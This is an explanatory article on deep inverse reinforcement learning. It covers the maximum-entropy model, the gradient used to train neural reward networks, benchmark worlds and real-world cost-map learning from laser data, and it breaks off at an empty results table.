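# Deep inverse reinforcement learning: learning neural network reward functions from demonstrations

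## Inverse reinforcement learning, the maximum-entropy model and the limits of linear rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which scores each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the reward function is often the hard part. Most adults can drive, but hardly any of them could write a formula that trades speed against comfort and safety the way they do. IRL would infer that formula from recordings of their driving. Deep IRL represents the reward function with a neural network, so the reward can depend on camera images, laser scans or other raw data instead of a short list of hand-picked quantities.

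The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts, and a reward $r$ for each state or each pair of state and action. Many versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Following a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert, which most methods assume is near-optimal. IRL infers the reward from the demonstrations and the rest of the MDP. Roboticists often work with a cost $c = -r$ instead of a reward.

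Route choice is the standard everyday example. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 moves at intersections as actions. The demonstrations were GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks and split into about 13,000 trips. The aim was to learn how the drivers weighed time, safety, stress, fuel and other factors.

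### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

If a driver always takes the motorway, a penalty on travel time could explain the choice, but so could a penalty on traffic lights or a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every route optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) treats this degeneracy, in which many different reward functions make the same policy optimal, as a key issue.

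Some of the differences between these rewards are harmless. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the optimal policy never changes when one rescales a reward or adds a "potential-based shaping" term, which only moves reward between steps. Other differences do change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states the demonstrator never visited, so they show up when the reward is used in a new setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that the reward stays ambiguous even given perfect information about optimal behaviour, so more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. They prove that, for agents whose choices include some randomness, one can resolve the ambiguity by observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation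 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward leave which kinds of data unchanged, so that users can check whether the remaining ambiguity matters for their purpose.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes a second gap from the first. Any IRL algorithm needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, but for humans the true relationship is very complex.

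Somebody who only wants to copy the expert can live with all this. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner may never recover the expert's reward and still perform almost as well as the expert under it. Their argument needs a linear reward,

$$r(s) = \theta^\top f(s),$$

where $f(s)$ is a list of features, meaning measurable properties of a state, and $\theta$ is a list of weights. For the taxis, 22 features recorded how many miles of each kind of road a route contained and how many turns of each kind. If two policies produce the same expected feature totals, they earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so it is enough to match the expert's totals.

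### The maximum-entropy model

Matching the totals still leaves a choice, because many different mixtures of routes have the same totals. Ziebart and his co-authors settled it with the principle of maximum entropy: among all distributions that satisfy the constraints, take the most spread-out one, which adds no preference that the data do not require. The result is the maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) model,

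$$P(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(R(\tau)\big), \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp\big(R(\tau')\big),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the trajectory and $Z$, the partition function, adds up the exponentials over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities sum to one. Two routes with equal reward are equally likely. One extra unit of reward makes a route $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. A slightly bad route therefore keeps some probability, and the model can absorb the mistakes of a real driver.

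MaxEnt assigns probabilities to whole routes. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first road, MaxEnt gives each a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities one action at a time gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, and these probabilities change for the return trip. On 7,403 test trips, Ziebart and colleagues found that the most likely route under MaxEnt shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.7% for the best version of the action-by-action model and 72.4% for the fastest route by expected travel time. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning drivers' preferences.

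$Z$ is hard to compute. With four actions per step and fifty steps, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, action sequences to sum over, and the sum changes whenever the reward does. In a small MDP with known transitions, dynamic programming avoids enumerating the sequences. Let $Z_s$ be the sum over all trajectories that start in state $s$. It equals $e^{r(s)}$ times the sum of the $Z$ values of the states one action away, so one backward sweep per time step computes $Z_s$ for every state. The ratios between these values give the action probabilities, and a forward sweep then gives the state visitation frequencies, the expected number of visits to each state. This method requires listing the states, which is impossible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles. In that setting, Gleave and Toyer note, computing $Z$ is as hard as solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

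### Actions with uncertain outcomes

The formula treats the agent as choosing a whole trajectory. This is exact only if the start is fixed and every action has one certain outcome, which is roughly the case on a road map. For other cases, the 2008 paper multiplied each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour.

The approximation can be badly wrong. In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a certain two-step path, or try a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. The shortcut's expected reward is −49.5. Without discounting, the approximation gives the certain path a weight of $e$, the successful shortcut $e/2$ and the failed shortcut almost nothing, so the agent takes the shortcut with a probability of about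 one third. If later rewards are discounted strongly enough, the shortcut becomes more probable than the certain path.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, repaired this by maximising a different quantity, causal entropy. It measures the uncertainty of each action given only what the agent has seen so far, so that future luck cannot influence present choices. The policy comes from a recursion, here in Gleave and Toyer's notation:

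$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \quad V(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a), \quad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

This is value iteration, the textbook method for solving an MDP, with a soft maximum (log-sum-exp) in place of the usual maximum. The causal version averages future values over the possible outcomes, while the older approximation averages their exponentials, so a rare outcome with very high value dominates the average. In the shortcut example, this change lowers the probability of gambling from one third to about $e^{-50.5}$. When outcomes are certain, the two versions are the same, and $\log Z$ equals $V$ at the starting state.

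The causal form is still the usual starting point for new theory. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with so many players that each one responds only to the overall behavior of the population. But many neural methods that estimate $Z$ from samples keep the simple form, which assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes.

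### The gradient for a linear reward

Training looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For a linear reward the gradient of the average log-probability is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \tilde f - \sum_s D_s\, f(s),$$

where $\tilde f$ is the average feature total in the demonstrations and $D_s$ is the state visitation frequency under the current model. In words: demonstrated feature counts minus expected feature counts. If the taxi drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight on motorway miles goes up. Training stops when the two totals agree, and with certain outcomes there are no false peaks on the way.

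Suppose a driver can get to work by ten miles of motorway or six miles of local road, and chooses the motorway on eight days out of ten. The demonstrations then average 8 motorway miles and 1.2 local miles per trip. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of 0.5 ($Z = 2$) and expects 5 motorway miles and 3 local miles. The gradient is the demonstrated miles minus the expected miles, $(+3, -1.8)$. Training ends when the model also gives the motorway a probability of 0.8, which happens when $10\,\theta_{\text{motorway}} - 6\,\theta_{\text{local}} = \log 4 \approx 1.39$.

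That is one equation with two unknowns, so the reward is ambiguous again. Maximum entropy picks out one distribution over the observed choices, but many rewards can produce it. Gradient ascent from zero ends at about +0.10 per motorway mile and −0.06 per local mile. Weights of −0.05 and −0.31, for a driver who dislikes every mile but local ones more, fit the ten days equally well. If the driver had to choose between ten and twenty miles of motorway, the first weights would make the longer road nearly three times as likely as the shorter, while the second would make the shorter road more likely.

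### What a weighted sum cannot express

In a linear reward, each feature adds a fixed amount per unit, regardless of the other features. Many ordinary preferences instead depend on how features combine. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), simulated a driver who goes as fast as possible except close to a police vehicle. A penalty on speed slows this car everywhere, and a penalty on being near police makes it avoid them even when it is driving slowly.

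Binaryworld, a benchmark from *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015), is a clear example of a reward that is not linear in the features. Every cell of a grid is randomly blue or red. Each cell has nine binary features, which give the colours of the cells in the 3×3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

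No choice of weights can reproduce this reward. Each of the nine positions is blue in a fraction $k/9$ of the patterns with $k$ blue cells, so a linear reward averaged over those patterns is a constant plus $k/9$ times the sum of the weights. This is a straight line in $k$, but the true reward is zero at three, positive at four, negative at five and zero again at six, which no straight line can match. If the rewards are +1 and −1 and all 512 patterns are equally common, the best least-squares line gives about +0.05 to a cell with four blue neighbours. It gives its highest value, about +0.49, to cells with no blue at all, whose true reward is zero. A linear model could represent the reward with one extra feature that equals 1 when exactly four cells are blue and another for five, but only a designer who already knew the rule would add them.

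### Nonlinear rewards before deep networks

Several groups tried to build the missing features automatically. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, by Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, uses costs instead of rewards and builds on maximum margin planning, which looks for a cost function that gives the demonstrated path a lower cost than every other path by a margin. Their algorithm, MMPBoost, plans a path under the current cost function, trains a small classifier to separate places on that path from places on the human's path, and adds the classifier's output to the cost function as a new feature. Each round raises the cost where the planner strays from the human's path. Given only a grey aerial photograph and blurred copies of it, a linear cost function did little better than straight lines between start and goal, while MMPBoost came close to the human routes. Its first feature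 was roughly a road detector. After a few rounds on 301 examples of a person steering an off-road robot, MMPBoost also had a lower loss than a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests.

However, boosting cannot discard irrelevant features. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) tested it on a simulated highway with many distractor features. Boosting mispredicted 27.2% of the expert's actions, against 27.0% for plain linear planning and 22.9% for the paper's own method. Its car averaged a speed of 1.07, while the expert averaged 2.41. Margin methods also have trouble with imperfect demonstrators, since there may be no cost function under which a flawed path beats all others.

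The rival method, FIRL, starts from a large collection of simple yes-or-no features, and Levine and colleagues combine the relevant ones by logical "and". This suits Objectworld, a grid of coloured objects where a cell has positive reward if it lies within three cells of one colour and within two of another, and negative reward if only the first condition holds. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim needed only four such conjunctions for Objectworld, compared with FIRL's 21, and a person can read them as rules. But an expert must supply the simple features in advance, and the reward can only be piecewise constant. Conjunctions are also poorly suited to rewards that depend on counting, as in Binaryworld. Wulfmeier and colleagues say Binaryworld requires $2^9$ conjunctions, one per pattern, and covering only the patterns with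 nonzero reward would still take 252.

Gaussian processes are more flexible than linear rewards. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which a kernel, a formula for similarity, sets how closely the values at two points should agree. GPIRL, introduced by Levine and colleagues in 2011, learns reward values at a limited set of "inducing points" in feature space and interpolates between them. It also learns how much each feature counts towards similarity. With 16 or more example paths on Objectworld, GPIRL's rewards led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, while linear MaxEnt did worse.

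Each GPIRL training step inverts a matrix, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of inducing points, and a more intricate reward needs more of them. The likelihood also has several peaks, so GPIRL restarts the search from random positions when it uses its more flexible kernel. A more fundamental limit is that the standard kernel favours rewards that vary smoothly with the features, and the reward in Binaryworld does not. Turning a single cell from red to blue can flip the reward from positive to negative, while two patterns of four blue cells can differ in eight of the nine places and have the same reward. GPIRL could reconstruct the reward for some of the patterns in the demonstrations but gave inaccurate values for new ones, and it needed more demonstrations than a neural network to do well.

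## How demonstrations train a reward network when planning can be solved exactly

Unlike an image classifier, a reward network has no correct labels to learn from, because nobody observes the reward of a road segment or a grid cell. The demonstrations only record where somebody went. Wulfmeier and colleagues showed, in a method usually called Deep MaxEnt, that the maximum-entropy model turns these records into an error signal for every state. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how each weight of a network affects its output, can then train the network on that signal.

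### The gradient

Let a network with weights $\theta$ assign a reward $r(s)$ to every state, and let $\mu_D(s)$ be the average number of visits that a demonstration makes to $s$. The average total reward of a demonstration is then $\sum_s \mu_D(s)\,r(s)$, so its average log-probability under the MaxEnt model is

$$L = \sum_s \mu_D(s)\, r(s) - \log Z.$$

Now raise the reward of a single state slightly. The sum grows at the rate $\mu_D(s)$. Writing $N_s(\tau)$ for the number of times trajectory $\tau$ visits $s$, the other term grows at the rate

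$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial r(s)} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_\tau N_s(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)} = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, N_s(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)],$$

which is the state visitation frequency under the current model. The difference between the two rates is the error for that state. If the demonstrators visit a place more often than the model expects, its reward should go up.

Nothing so far depends on how the network computes $r(s)$. The chain rule brings in the weights:

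$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_D(s) - \mathbb{E}[\mu(s)]\big)\, \frac{\partial r(s)}{\partial \theta}.$$

Planning supplies the bracketed term and backpropagation supplies the last factor, so one can change either the network architecture or the planning code without changing the other.

The linear method of Ziebart and his co-authors is the one-layer case, a network with a single linear output connected to every feature and no bias term. If $r(s) = \theta^\top f(s)$, then $\partial r(s)/\partial\theta$ is $f(s)$, and the formula becomes demonstrated feature counts minus expected feature counts. A bias would add the same amount to the reward at every step, and its gradient would be the demonstrators' average number of steps minus the model's.

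Gleave and Toyer derive the same rule for the causal-entropy model, in which actions may have uncertain outcomes. There the soft value $V$ of the starting state takes the place of $\log Z$, and its gradient obeys

$$\nabla_\theta V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big(\nabla_\theta r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta V(s')\big]\Big).$$

Unrolled over time, this is the expected discounted sum of reward gradients along the model's own trajectories. The derivation assumes that transitions in the demonstrations occur as often as the transition model predicts. With few demonstrations this is only roughly true, so the rule is approximate when transitions are random.

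Gleave and Toyer also point out that the maximum-entropy argument no longer justifies the model when the reward is nonlinear, because a network has no fixed features whose totals it could match. The method is then just maximum likelihood estimation of the reward, which means choosing the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. They add that it still appears to work well in practice.

### One training step

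A very small example is enough to follow a whole training step. A driver goes from a start to a goal by one of two roads. Each road is one state with one feature $f$, which is 1 for the first road and 2 for the second, and 80% of the demonstrations take the first road. The network has one hidden unit and two weights,

$$r = w\,\max(0,\, v f),$$

and both weights start at 1. The start and the goal have a reward of zero.

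The step begins with a forward pass, in which the network computes the reward of every state. The first road gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 2.

Soft value iteration then finds the policy for these rewards, using the recursion for $Q$ and $V$ from the previous section without discounting. Wulfmeier and colleagues start with $V = 0$ at the goal and $V = -\infty$ everywhere else, where $-\infty$ means that no route to the goal is known yet. They reset the goal's value to 0 in every sweep. Finite values spread outwards from the goal by one step per sweep, and iteration stops when no value changes by more than a small tolerance. In the example, $V$ becomes 1 on the first road, 2 on the second and $\log(e + e^2) = 2.313$ at the start. The policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a) - V(s))$, so the first road has probability $e^{1 - 2.313} = 0.269$.

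Policy propagation then computes the expected visits in a forward sweep. It places a probability of 1 on the start, moves that probability forward one step at a time according to the policy and the transition model, removes whatever reaches the goal, and adds up the probability that passes through each state. Here the first road gets 0.269 expected visits per trip and the second gets 0.731.

Subtracting these from the demonstrated visits gives the error map, +0.531 for the first road and −0.531 for the second. Backpropagation multiplies each road's error by the derivatives of its reward with respect to the weights, then sums over the roads. While $vf$ is positive, these derivatives are $\partial r/\partial w = vf$ and $\partial r/\partial v = wf$. Here both equal 1 for the first road and 2 for the second, so the gradient for each weight is $0.531 \times 1 - 0.531 \times 2 = -0.531$. A gradient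 step of size 0.5 lowers both weights to 0.734, and the probability of the first road rises from 0.269 to 0.368.

According to the error map, the reward on the first road should have risen, but it fell from 1 to 0.54. The network uses the same weights for both roads, so it could reduce the gap only by lowering both rewards, the second by more. On a real map, sharing weights also lets the network apply what it has learned to places the demonstrators never visited.

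No gradient passes through the planner, because the derivative of $\log Z$ already accounts for how the policy responds to a change in reward. The program can therefore treat the expected visits as constants. The Python package econirl does this by minimising a stand-in loss, which multiplies the reward for each state and action by its expected visits minus its demonstrated visits, then sums the results. The gradient of this loss is the chain-rule formula with its sign reversed. The pseudocode in *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024), a radar application, likewise detaches the rewards from gradient tracking before they enter value iteration.

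Wulfmeier and colleagues also add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They treat it as a prior belief about the weights, so training maximises the joint probability of the demonstrations and the weights.

### Where training can stall

The example is solved when the model also takes the first road 80% of the time, which requires $r_1 - r_2 = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. When $v$ is positive, $r_1 - r_2 = -wv$, so the network can produce this difference with a negative $w$, for instance $w = -1.39$ and $v = 1$. Whether gradient ascent reaches such a solution depends on the initial weights.

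Training that starts from $w = v = 1$ does not match the demonstrations. The two weights receive identical gradients at every step, so they stay equal, and $wv = w^2$ cannot become negative. Both weights shrink towards zero, and the probability of the first road rises slowly to 0.5. At zero the error map is still +0.3 and −0.3, but the network's derivatives with respect to both weights are zero, so the error no longer changes them.

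| Start ($w$, $v$) | Training ends near | Probability of first road |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 1 | −1.06, 1.31 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0.5 | 0.82, −0.01 | 0.5 |

If training starts from $w = 0.5$ and $v = 1$ with the same step size, $w$ crosses zero on the third step while $v$ is still positive, and training goes on to reach the target. If the starting values are swapped, $v$ crosses zero instead. The hidden unit then outputs zero for both roads and its gradient is zero, so the weights never change again.

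A linear reward $r = \theta f$ has none of these traps. $\log Z$ is a convex function of the rewards, so $L$ is concave in them, and it stays concave in $\theta$ when the rewards are linear in $\theta$. $L$ has a single peak, at $\theta = -1.39$, and gradient ascent reaches it from any start. In the network, $L$ is still concave in the rewards, but the rewards depend nonlinearly on the weights, and this creates the traps.

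Practical networks have many hidden units with random starting weights, so an exact balance is very unlikely and a few dead units do little harm. But a single peak is no longer guaranteed, as was already the case for Gaussian-process IRL.

### Testing the method on invented worlds

The rewards that IRL recovers are ambiguous, so comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number means little. The usual measure is the expected value difference, which compares behaviour instead:

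$$\text{EVD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi^*\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t) \,\Big|\, \hat\pi\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the true reward $r$, $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the learned reward, and EVD scores both with the true reward. An EVD of zero means that planning with the learned reward loses nothing. If the first road's true reward is $\ln 4$ higher than the second's, the stalled network, whose weights are tiny but still positive, ranks the second road higher and has an EVD of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The measure needs a known true reward, so it works only in worlds that the experimenters have made up. It also ignores errors in the learned reward in places where neither policy goes.

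Wulfmeier and colleagues drew demonstrations from the optimal policy but made 30% of the actions random, to imitate an imperfect expert. After training, they computed the EVD on the same map and on transfer maps, which were new random maps without demonstrations. A method can do well on the training map by attaching the right reward to the wrong feature, but it then does worse on a new map, where that feature appears in different places. The network had two hidden layers and computed each cell's reward from that cell's features alone.

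The first benchmark was Objectworld, on a grid of 32×32 cells. The features of a cell were either its distances to the nearest object of each colour or yes-or-no values for whether each distance was below a threshold. Gaussian-process IRL again did better than linear MaxEnt. With both kinds of features, the network needed more demonstrations to match Gaussian-process IRL. Adding irrelevant colours hurt neither method much, although the network overfitted slightly more as the number of colours grew.

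Binaryworld reversed the ranking. Its reward depends on how many of nine neighbouring cells are blue, and counting is easy for a network. With $k$ blue cells, one hidden layer of four units is enough:

$$r = \max(0, k-3) - 3\max(0, k-4) + 3\max(0, k-5) - \max(0, k-6).$$

This gives +1 at four, −1 at five and 0 for every other count. Training has to find such weights from behaviour alone. In the experiments, the network recovered the reward with high accuracy from 128 demonstrations, while Gaussian-process IRL and linear MaxEnt did not.

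Binaryworld also shows why the transfer maps matter. A random map of 32×32 cells would lack roughly one in seven of the 512 possible nine-cell patterns. A method that learns a separate reward for each pattern can therefore score well on its training map and then meet patterns it has never seen on a new one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) found this problem with ordinary Gaussian-process IRL, which did satisfactorily on the training map and much worse on transfer maps.

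Jin and colleagues' own method stacks two Gaussian processes. The first re-describes each cell, and the second assigns a reward to the new description. It did far better on the transfer maps. Cells with different rewards were mixed together when plotted by their original features but formed separate clusters when plotted by the learned ones. The advantage in Binaryworld therefore seems to come from learning a new description of the state, which models other than neural networks can also do. They also argue that a deep Gaussian process needs less data than a deep network, though they did not test a neural reward network as a baseline.

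*Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Werling and colleagues, 2020) tested Deep MaxEnt on Objectworld again, as a baseline for a new method. Deep MaxEnt generalised very well with 8 to 256 demonstrations of eight steps each, but with 512 its EVD rose significantly and varied widely across the five runs. Extra data should not make a learned reward worse, so the training procedure is probably the cause, and a larger dataset may not make Deep MaxEnt more reliable.

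### Learning the features as well

In these tests the network still received hand-designed features. Wulfmeier and colleagues removed them in a further experiment on both benchmarks. The input for each cell recorded only which objects stood on it, so the network had to compute distances and neighbourhood counts itself.

For this they used a fully convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole map and outputs a reward map of the same size. The earlier tests used filters one cell wide, which is equivalent to running the same small network on each cell separately. The new network had five layers, with 3×3 filters in the first two, so each reward could depend on a 5×5 block of cells. That block covers the whole neighbourhood that matters in Binaryworld and nearly all of the circle of radius three that matters in Objectworld. The training rule stays the same, since the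 error map has one entry per cell and backpropagation handles all cells in a single pass.

The network needed more demonstrations because it had more parameters to set, but its EVD converged towards that of the version with designed features. It could not have done better, because the true rewards in these worlds are computed from exactly those features. Wulfmeier and colleagues expected learned features to help with real sensor data, where designed features discard information. *Watch This* (2016) applied the same gradient to sensor measurements from urban streets.

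They were not worried that the network needs a lot of data. They argued that a robot that drives all day collects demonstrations easily, and that the time a network takes to evaluate a reward does not grow with the number of demonstrations, as it can for a Gaussian process. This argument is good for vehicles but weaker for tasks where each demonstration takes an expert's time.

### What exact planning requires

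The method needs a transition model because it computes expected visits by running the policy through one. It also needs a list of states short enough to sweep through many times for each weight update. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these requirements limit classic MaxEnt IRL to small, discrete problems. Both still apply when the reward is a neural network. econirl, for example, requires transition matrices to train its neural reward.

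When the transition model is missing, one can estimate it from the demonstrations, as in the radar application, but errors in the model can then distort the learned reward. For example, if a map shows an open passage that is in fact blocked, the planner routes traffic through it, but the demonstrators never go there. Training then lowers the passage's reward until the planned routes match the demonstrated ones. The learned reward predicts the routes correctly but is wrong about the drivers' preferences.

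Errors in the input features have a similar effect. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map data wrongly marked as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. Training gave the gated segment a large positive reward to compensate. This correction was useful for route planning, but interpreting the reward as a human preference would wrongly suggest that drivers like the gate.

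The number of states is usually the harder limit. Dividing each of a robot arm's seven joint angles into ten positions gives ten million states, and adding ten speeds per joint gives $10^{14}$. Even on a 32×32 Objectworld, Kalweit and colleagues needed about eight hours on an ordinary processor to run linear MaxEnt to convergence, most of it spent on repeated planning. Doing only one sweep of value iteration per update made each update faster but required so many more updates that the total rose to 12.2 hours.

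Their alternative solves the planning problem once and took under two minutes. It assumes that the expert picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's optimal long-term value. The observed action frequencies therefore determine the differences between these values, and solving a system of linear equations in each state gives the reward. The exact version treats every state separately and cannot generalise, so Deep MaxEnt beat it when there were few demonstrations.

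A road network is a favourable case for exact planning, because each segment leads to only a few others and each turn reliably takes the car where intended. The Google team trained rewards by planning on a graph of 200 million states, which they split by region, and the final model took 1.4 GPU-years to train. They also shortened the planning by starting each value at the reward of the best single route to the destination instead of at $-\infty$, which made MaxEnt training 16% faster. Planning softly for ten steps and then following the single best route was 70% faster than full MaxEnt and slightly more accurate.

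In this work, soft value iteration also failed to converge when the rewards came close to zero, and the loss jumped. This happens because $Z$ sums over all routes, including those with loops. On a large grid with four moves per cell, no discounting and the same reward $r$ everywhere, each extra step multiplies the number of routes by about four and the weight of each by $e^{r}$, so the sum stays finite only if $r$ is below about $-\ln 4 \approx -1.39$. Discounting or fixing the number of steps removes the problem. The Google team kept full MaxEnt stable by choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules carefully.

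Their comparison across nine metropolitan areas is also the largest test of whether a neural reward improves on a linear one with all else equal. The table shows how often the best route under each MaxEnt reward exactly matched the driver's route.

| Reward in MaxEnt training | Exact matches, driving | Exact matches, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Neural network | 45.4% | 49.6% |
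| One free parameter per road segment | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Network plus free parameters | 50.1% | 54.9% |

The network alone barely beat the weighted sum, although it assigned the observed driving routes a higher probability. Its inputs were a few quantities, such as predicted travel time, distance and road type, that engineers had already chosen because they matter. Much more of the improvement came from giving each road segment its own reward, which corrects local errors but gives no information about roads outside the training map. Binaryworld is the opposite extreme, because its reward depends entirely on a combination of features.

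A grid map around a vehicle meets both conditions because it has only a few thousand cells and simple moves between them. For robot arms and other continuous systems, later methods estimate $Z$ from sampled trajectories instead of computing the exact sum.

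## Fully convolutional networks that turn sensor data into cost maps

In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner moved Deep MaxEnt from artificial grid worlds to a real vehicle. They had in mind a light electric cart that carries people between places such as a railway station and a shopping centre, mostly on footpaths and cycle lanes, among bollards, kerbs, steep ramps and pedestrians. Engineers usually write a vehicle's cost map by hand, deciding which laser readings count as an obstacle and how much room to leave around it. In *Watch This*, a network instead outputs a reward for every cell of a grid, and negating these rewards gives the cost map.

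### From laser scan to grid

Two laser scanners on the cart each produce a cloud of three-dimensional points. A program uses the known position and angle of each scanner to put all the points in one coordinate frame, then sorts them into a flat 25 m by 25 m grid on the ground, with 10,000 cells that are each 0.25 m wide. Each cell stores the mean height of its points, the variance of their heights, and a 1 or 0 for whether any scan reached it. The height variance is near zero on flat tarmac and high in cells that contain a kerb or a tree trunk. The third number distinguishes flat ground from ground that no laser beam hit. The grid is laid out like a small image with three channels, so an image network can process it.

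To put the driven paths on the same grid, the program estimates the cart's motion by comparing successive images from a stereo camera, draws each path onto the grid and lists the cells it passes through. It then deletes repeated cells, because otherwise a driver who waited for a pedestrian would seem to strongly prefer that spot. A 15 m path covers about 60 cells, and training compares the visits along it with the expected visits that the planner computes from the current reward map.

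This format discards speed, and the resulting cost map covers only stationary things. In Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner's examples, pedestrians appear as bright spots in the height variance but do not show up in the learned costs. This suited their cart because a separate module adjusted its speed to moving obstacles.

Laser points spread out with distance, so the same stretch of path produces different patterns at three metres and at twelve. Researchers therefore cut the recordings into overlapping trajectories and paired them with grids from different positions, so that the network trained on the same ground from several distances, which improved performance significantly.

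### Three networks

All three networks are fully convolutional, so the reward of a cell depends on a patch of the grid around it. The patch has to be at least as large as the cart plus some ground on each side, because a cell is passable only if the whole cart fits there.

The standard network applies a stack of small filters at full resolution. It has trouble far from the cart, where the points are sparse and the same surface can appear as many different patterns of filled and empty cells. More filters could match more of these patterns but would also make overfitting more likely.

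The pooling network adds max-pooling, which divides a map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. With 2×2 blocks, a strong response in any one of the four cells gives the same output. The later layers then need fewer filters, and small gaps in the data matter less. However, pooling discards the position within each block, so after one such step the output no longer shows which quarter of a half-metre block a bollard stands in. This matters because the cart may have to drive between two bollards with little room to spare.

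The multi-scale network has two parallel branches, one that pools and one that keeps exact positions, and a later layer combines them. The design comes from Deep Jet, an earlier network for labelling images. Deep Jet adds the outputs of its branches, but the multi-scale network concatenates them, stacking them as separate channels. If $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of the two branches at some cell, adding passes on only $a + b$. Concatenating passes on both numbers, so the next layer can learn weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and compute $w_1 a + w_2 b$.

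Adding makes sense in Deep Jet because each branch outputs scores for the same labels, and the sum of two scores for "car" is still a score for "car". In the cost network, the channels have no fixed meaning. One branch might output high values at sharp edges and the other in wide open areas. A place with an edge value of 2 and an openness value of 3 would then get the same sum as a place with 3 and 2, although the two may need very different costs.

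### The Milton Keynes study

The recordings come from Milton Keynes in England, where 13 drivers drove a modified golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes every two weeks for a year, covering more than 120 km in total. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner cut the recordings into over 25,000 trajectories of about 15 m, trained on a random 95% of them and tested on the rest. The trajectories total about 375 km, so each stretch of driving appears in about three of them on average. Most test paths therefore probably overlap with training paths, and the results show how well the networks reproduce driving in places they have already trained on.

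The baseline was the hand-made cost map that ran on the group's vehicles. It marked cells with large height variance as obstacles and cells without laser data as impassable. It then widened every obstacle by the radius of the smallest circle that encloses the golf cart. The cart is longer than it is wide, so this closed some gaps that it could drive through.

The study used three measures. The first is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the path the driver took. The second is the modified Hausdorff distance (MHD), which compares the driven path $A$ with a path $B$ sampled from the model:

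$$\text{MHD}(A,B) = \max\Big(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\min_{b \in B}\lVert a-b\rVert,\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A}\lVert a-b\rVert\Big).$$

The MHD averages the distance from each point on one path to the nearest point on the other. It does this in both directions and keeps the larger average. Both measures are averaged over 1,000 test paths, and the MHD uses ten sampled paths for each.

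The third measure, the missed-path rate, concerns collisions. A path counts as blocked if its cost on the map exceeds a chosen limit. The researchers drew artificial paths that run into obstacles and set the limit so that all of them counted as blocked, giving zero false positives. The paths that people really drove were free of collisions, and the missed-path rate is the share of them that the same limit also blocks.

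| Cost map | Missed paths at zero false positives | MHD | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
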